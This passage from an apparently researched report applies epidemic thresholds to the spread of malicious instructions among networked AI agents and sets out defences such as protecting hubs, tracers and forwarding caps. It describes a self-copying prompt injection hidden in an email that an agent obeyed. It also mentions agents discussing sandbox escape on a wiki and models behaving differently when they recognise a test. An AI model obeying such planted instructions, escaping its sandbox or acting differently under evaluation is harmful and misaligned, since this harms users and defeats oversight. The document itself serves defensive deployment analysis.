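The board acted as a hub, though it was a set of directories and not an agent. If it counts as a node, the network is a star with about 1,200 links. Linking every pair of agents that used the board gives about 719,000 links, and the same method produced millions for Moltbook's general community. Many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, but messages they had left on the board could still reach agents that started later. In the standard models, a contagion disappears once no node is infected, but it can survive if a shared file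 stores it.

Influence on the board was uneven. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share of agents could be anywhere between about 17 and 48 per cent.

These data would still be difficult to fit with a spreading model. OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so participation grew partly because there were more agents to find the board. Some communication took place on other boards or is missing from the data. Agents also believed that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, although METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. They told each other about the supposed check on the board, but the belief also came from their reading of a paper about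 the test, so counting the agents that held it would overstate how far it spread by contact.

Another shared board of this kind was a German wiki. According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted 18,000 messages there over six weeks. They used 3,700 names, but one agent can use several, so even the number of nodes is uncertain.

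### Self-copying instructions in simulation

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some malicious instructions can make its models copy those instructions into their output. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that an automated attacker found them in June, in simulated tasks involving email, files, code comments and Slack. OpenAI observed no effects outside simulation.

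A Chinese trade-press report, CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), describes the simplest example. A user asked an agent to answer an email and book a training session. The email contained hidden instructions to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end. The agent followed them, so its reply contained the same instructions.

These examples are not enough to estimate $R$, because each shows only a single agent copying an instruction, not a chain of agents passing it on. As before, $R$ is the number of agents that read the output, $n$, times the chance $q$ that each one obeys and copies the instruction. OpenAI's examples show that $q$ can be above zero for the models it tested, but they don't show how large $n$ is, which depends on the deployment. The reply in the email example goes back to the sender, so it might reach no new agents, while a file in a shared code repository might reach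 dozens.

$q$ will also change from one model to the next. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI now includes self-copying instructions in the attacks it uses for training, and that it expects future models to resist them better. An operator who upgrades only some agents would then be running models with different values of $q$.

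## What a threshold can support in a deployment guideline

An operator about to connect hundreds of agents would probably like a numerical limit, such as a maximum number of links per agent or a maximum R. Official and industry guidance does not appear to contain one. So far such limits have come only from research papers, and a guideline that adopted one would need to include several conditions.

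### What current guidance asks for

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that errors can spread and grow as agents interact, and that agents built on the same model may fail in the same way, though evidence of such failures in deployed systems is still limited. The report's "risk thresholds" are limits on acceptable risk that trigger a response when a system exceeds them. A spreading threshold is different because it does not determine how much spread is acceptable. The report says there is no established way to validate developers' decisions about acceptable risk before release.

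*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) recommends monitoring whole networks as well as single agents, and giving extra security to the systems that many others depend on. It warns that a gradual change in connections can cause a sudden change in how a network behaves, but gives no figure for when to expect the sudden change.

The most practical advice is in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). It recommends that organisations log what agents send each other, limit the memory they share, test them together as well as separately, and deploy them gradually. It also recommends an alert when an agent repeats a tool call too often within a set period, but each organisation decides how many repeats are too many and whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

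*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, comes closest to measuring spread. In one of its examples, several agents run a manufacturer's supply chain and one misreads a sales figure. The report suggests planting the same error in an isolated copy of the system and adding up the money wasted on materials, overtime and shipping. It sets no limit on waste, because the acceptable amount depends on the organisation.

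Other guidance is less specific about spread. OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, lists cascading failures among its ten main risks for agent applications. The security company Aikido summarises the recommended defences as isolation boundaries, rate limits, circuit breakers and testing before deployment. The US standards agency NIST launched a programme on agent interoperability, identity and security in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing agents, but describes work on multi-agent systems as ongoing research.

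The numerical limits come from papers such as *Agent Smith*, which gives the condition $\beta \le 2\gamma$, and *Contagion Networks*, which requires a spectral radius below 1. Jenkins presents a framework of critical values as a foundation for deciding when multi-agent systems are safe to deploy. Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, considers it unclear how research on phase transitions and emergent behaviour applies to the security of interacting agents. Moltbook's threshold differs by a factor of about 400 between two definitions of a link, so official bodies seem right not to have set a universal number.

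### What a threshold claim has to state

An operator can still make a claim about one system, but "safe below R = 1" is too vague to check. The table shows what a checkable claim would have to include.

| What to state | Example | Likely error if the claim leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The contagion | Instructions that ask the reader to forward them | Too optimistic if the operator tested something that agents pass on less readily |
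| What counts as a link | One agent reads what another wrote, in a message or a shared file | Too optimistic if it misses a channel; too cautious if it counts contacts that agents never use |
| The map and its date | All agents and shared files, 1–14 November | Too optimistic if the system has gained links or hubs since then |
| How the operator measured transmission | 400 exposures of the current models during normal work | Too optimistic if the test message was unconvincing; too cautious if the agents had no other work |
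| The tolerated outbreak | At most a 1 in 1,000 chance, per introduction, of reaching more than 50 agents | Too optimistic, because outbreaks below the threshold can still be large |
| The margin | R is at most 0.6 after allowing for measurement error | Too optimistic if the true R is above the estimate |

For a simple contagion on a fixed network, a map with missing links can make the spectral R too low but never too high, because adding a link never lowers the spectral radius. For the same reason, including links that agents never use can only make it too high. To find links that a list of agents would miss, IMDA recommends taint tracing, which follows untrusted data through every workflow it could enter.

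The choice of model also affects how cautious a claim is. Treating a permanent correction as temporary makes the claim too cautious, and so does ignoring triangles when all else is equal. The claim is usually too optimistic if the model uses the average number of links in a network with hubs or ignores reinforcement from several agents. Bursts of messages can cause an error in either direction.

The tolerated outbreak deserves its own line because R = 0.9 and R = 0.5 are both below the threshold but carry very different risks. Suppose the number of agents that each infected agent infects follows a Poisson distribution, and the population is much larger than 50:

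| R | Chance that one introduction reaches more than 50 agents | Average wait for such an outbreak with 20 introductions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Less than 1 in a million | More than 200 years |
| 0.7 | 0.11% | 45 days |
| 0.9 | 4.2% | 1.2 days |

These figures are sensitive to how uneven transmission is. If infected agents recover at a constant rate, so some stay infected much longer than others, the chance at R = 0.7 rises to about 0.36 per cent and the average wait falls to two weeks.

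The margin also has to cover measurement error. If none of 100 test exposures transmits a malicious instruction, the true probability of transmission could still be as high as 3 per cent (the upper limit of a 95 per cent confidence interval). If each agent makes 40 exposures while infected, R could then be as high as 1.2, so the test would not show that the system is below the threshold.

IMDA recommends deciding in advance which changes, such as a model update or a modified tool, trigger a new review. The same changes should also invalidate a threshold claim until the operator has measured transmission again.

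### Protecting random agents or hubs

Thresholds can also help an operator choose between defences. The standard theory of immunisation assumes that a protected agent neither adopts a contagion nor passes it on. If the operator protects a share $g_k$ of the agents that have $k$ links, the degree-based formula becomes

$$R = \frac{\beta}{\mu}\,\frac{\sum_k k^2(1-g_k)P(k)}{\langle k\rangle}.$$

The average $\langle k\rangle$ still includes the protected agents, because infected agents keep wasting attempts on them.

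If the operator protects agents chosen at random, $g_k$ is the same share $g$ for every degree, and R is multiplied by $1-g$. The new value is below 1 when $g$ exceeds the classical herd immunity level, $1 - 1/R$. In the example of 980 agents with 4 links each and 20 hubs with 100 links each, where $\beta/\mu = 0.1$ and R is 3.64, the operator would have to protect 73 per cent of the agents.

Protecting the hubs takes far fewer. The ordinary agents contribute $0.98 \times 4^2 = 15.68$ to the mean squared degree and the hubs contribute $0.02 \times 100^2 = 200$. If the operator protects all 20 hubs, only the first term is left:

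$$R = 0.1 \times \frac{15.68}{5.92} = 0.26.$$

In the SIR model, the corresponding results are 69 per cent for random protection and R = 0.18 for protecting the hubs.

The advantage depends on finding the hubs. The next table shows what happens when some of the 20 agents the operator protects are not hubs.

| The 20 protected agents | R |
|---|---|
| 20 hubs | 0.26 |
| 16 hubs, 4 ordinary agents | 0.94 |
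| 15 hubs, 5 ordinary agents | 1.11 |
| 10 hubs, 10 ordinary agents | 1.95 |
| Chosen at random | 3.57 |

By this formula, the operator can miss four hubs but not five. The spectral threshold is stricter. If all the hubs are protected, no unprotected agent has more than four unprotected neighbours, so the spectral radius is at most 4 and R is at most 0.4, however the links are arranged. Missing a single hub with 100 unprotected neighbours raises the spectral radius to at least 10 and R to at least 1, which removes the guarantee. The contagion could linger around that hub but would be unlikely to spread widely, because the degree-based R is only 0.43.

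An operator who ranks agents by messages sent could easily protect the wrong ones. An agent that writes to 100 others but reads none of their output can't catch a contagion from them, so protecting it helps only if the contagion starts with that agent. A shared file that every agent reads and edits may not appear in the ranking.

Epidemiologists have a method that works without a list of hubs. The operator picks an agent at random and then protects one of its neighbours, also chosen at random. If links are random, this neighbour is a hub 34 per cent of the time. About 95 picks would protect 16 of the 20 hubs on average, along with about 60 ordinary agents, and bring R to about 0.92. The operator would need to protect about 8 per cent of the agents instead of 73 per cent, though an unlucky set of picks could still leave R above 1.

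The comparison also assumes that agents with more links cause more exposures. If every agent instead sends the same total number of messages, protecting the 20 hubs removes only the 34 per cent of exposures that would have reached them, and R would fall only from 3.64 to 2.4.

The 73 per cent figure for random protection is probably too high, since the spectral R for this network is only 1.6 to 2.6. To bring R down to 1, a filter that blocks the same share of exposures at every agent would have to block 38 to 62 per cent of them. That is still demanding for a filter that must recognise malicious instructions the operator has never seen.

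### Measuring spread in the working system

An operator whose logs show which agents read what can use them to map the network and help estimate the transmission rates. The operator fills a matrix with the expected number of times each agent would infect each of the others before recovering. The spectral radius of that matrix is an estimate of R. With a complete map and known rates, Silva and colleagues' spectral thresholds had a median error of 16 per cent, always on the cautious side.

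Incomplete logs can easily reverse that. If the logging system keeps a random half of all messages, the estimated R will be about half the true value. The method also gives an R of zero for a pipeline without loops.

To support the claim, an operator can simulate outbreaks on the recorded network and estimate the chance that one exceeds a chosen size. If none of 300 runs exceeds that size, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the chance is below 1 per cent, provided the recorded network and the transmission rule are right. The runs should include some that start at the hubs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, and suggests that smaller models, fine-tuned to behave like them in a limited setting, might be good enough. An operator would first have to check the smaller models against the real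 ones, because susceptibility differs so much between models.

An operator who uses tracers doesn't need a map. A tracer is a harmless message, such as an invented nickname for a project or a request to pass on a codeword, that the operator gives to a few agents to see how far it spreads. Each of these agents gets a slightly different version so the operator can trace each copy back to the agent that first received it.

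The operator needs to follow a tracer for at least two generations. In the 1,000-agent example, a randomly chosen agent infects 0.59 others on average, which is the well-mixed R. For the agents it infects, the degree-based formula gives an average of 3.64 further infections each, because about a third of them are hubs. An operator who started with 50 agents and stopped after one generation would see about 30 new infections and could wrongly conclude that the tracer was dying out.

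A tracer measures only its own spread, and a harmless codeword may spread more or less easily than a malicious instruction. A search for the tracer's exact wording will also miss paraphrases. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. After eight rewrites, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent. The operator therefore has to decide in advance how much a tracer can change and still count.

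Agents may also recognise a tracer as a test and behave differently, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models increasingly do in evaluations. A tracer that starts with one isolated agent will underestimate any contagion that needs several sources, so some trials should start with a group of neighbours.

### Limits that need no threshold

An operator can also limit spread directly, without knowing R. Suppose the software lets each agent forward a message to at most $m$ others and stops the message after $h$ steps. One introduction can then reach at most

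$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots + m^h$$

agents. With three recipients and three steps, the maximum is 40, even if every agent obeys the message. This limit is the same whether the population has 1,000 agents or a million. Repeated introductions still add up, since each can reach another 40.

The step count has to follow the content. If the software treats a reworded malicious instruction as a new message, the count restarts from zero. It is safer for everything an agent writes after reading a message to inherit that message's count. A shared file also bypasses the limit unless the software counts every reader as a recipient.

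Some organisations already use similar limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions that Anthropic caps how deeply agents can delegate tasks and how many can run at once. IMDA describes Cyber Sierra's system for filling in security questionnaires, which stops an agent if its answer still fails review after three attempts. The drug company MSD confines outside vendors' agents to those vendors' own platforms by default, which removes links between systems. IMDA advises organisations to enforce such limits in software where possible, because an agent may not follow a written instruction.

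A cap on messages per hour gives weaker protection. An agent that sends two messages an hour and holds a false claim for five hours can still expose other agents to it ten times. If each exposure has a one in five chance of passing the claim on, R is 2. The cap slows the outbreak and gives people more time to respond, but does not stop it. A cap on total actions, like the one that ended Microsoft's relay test, eventually does.

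All these caps also restrict ordinary work. If a coordinator has to send an announcement to 600 agents and each agent can forward it to only three others, the announcement needs six steps. But a limit of six steps would also let a malicious instruction reach up to 1,093 agents. The operator could exempt the coordinator from the cap and keep the three-step limit for everyone else, but would then have to protect the coordinator especially well.

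### Simple thresholds as a first screen

One can argue for keeping the well-mixed threshold because it is easy to calculate and often detects danger. An operator needs only the average number of links and a transmission rate, so they can calculate it before anyone has built the system. The well-mixed threshold was too high on 85 of Silva and colleagues' 99 networks. On those 85, a well-mixed R above 1 would have correctly indicated that a contagion could persist. A false alarm was possible only on the other 14.

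A well-mixed R below 1 is much less informative. On the median network, a contagion could persist once the well-mixed R reached about 0.27, and on about a quarter of the networks, at 0.1 or less. Treating R below 1 as a pass would also give operators an incentive to define links narrowly or measure transmission in a quiet week. It would be more sensible to use a high R to block a deployment than a low R to approve one.

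A slightly different calculation is better for approving systems. The spectral radius is never larger than the highest number of links that any agent has, so the operator can replace the average with that maximum. If

$$\frac{\beta}{\mu} \times k_{\max} < 1,$$

a simple contagion on a fixed undirected network must eventually die out, whatever the arrangement of the links. The 1,000-agent example fails this test with a value of 10, but passes with 0.4 once all 20 hubs are protected.

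This test will often be too strict. For the network of 100,000 agents and one coordinator with 600 links, it gives 60 when the spectral R is only 2.5. A system that fails may still be acceptable, and the operator can then calculate the spectral radius or simulate outbreaks. Even if the system passes, the operator still needs to check how large outbreaks are likely to be and whether agents become more likely to adopt a claim when several others repeat it.
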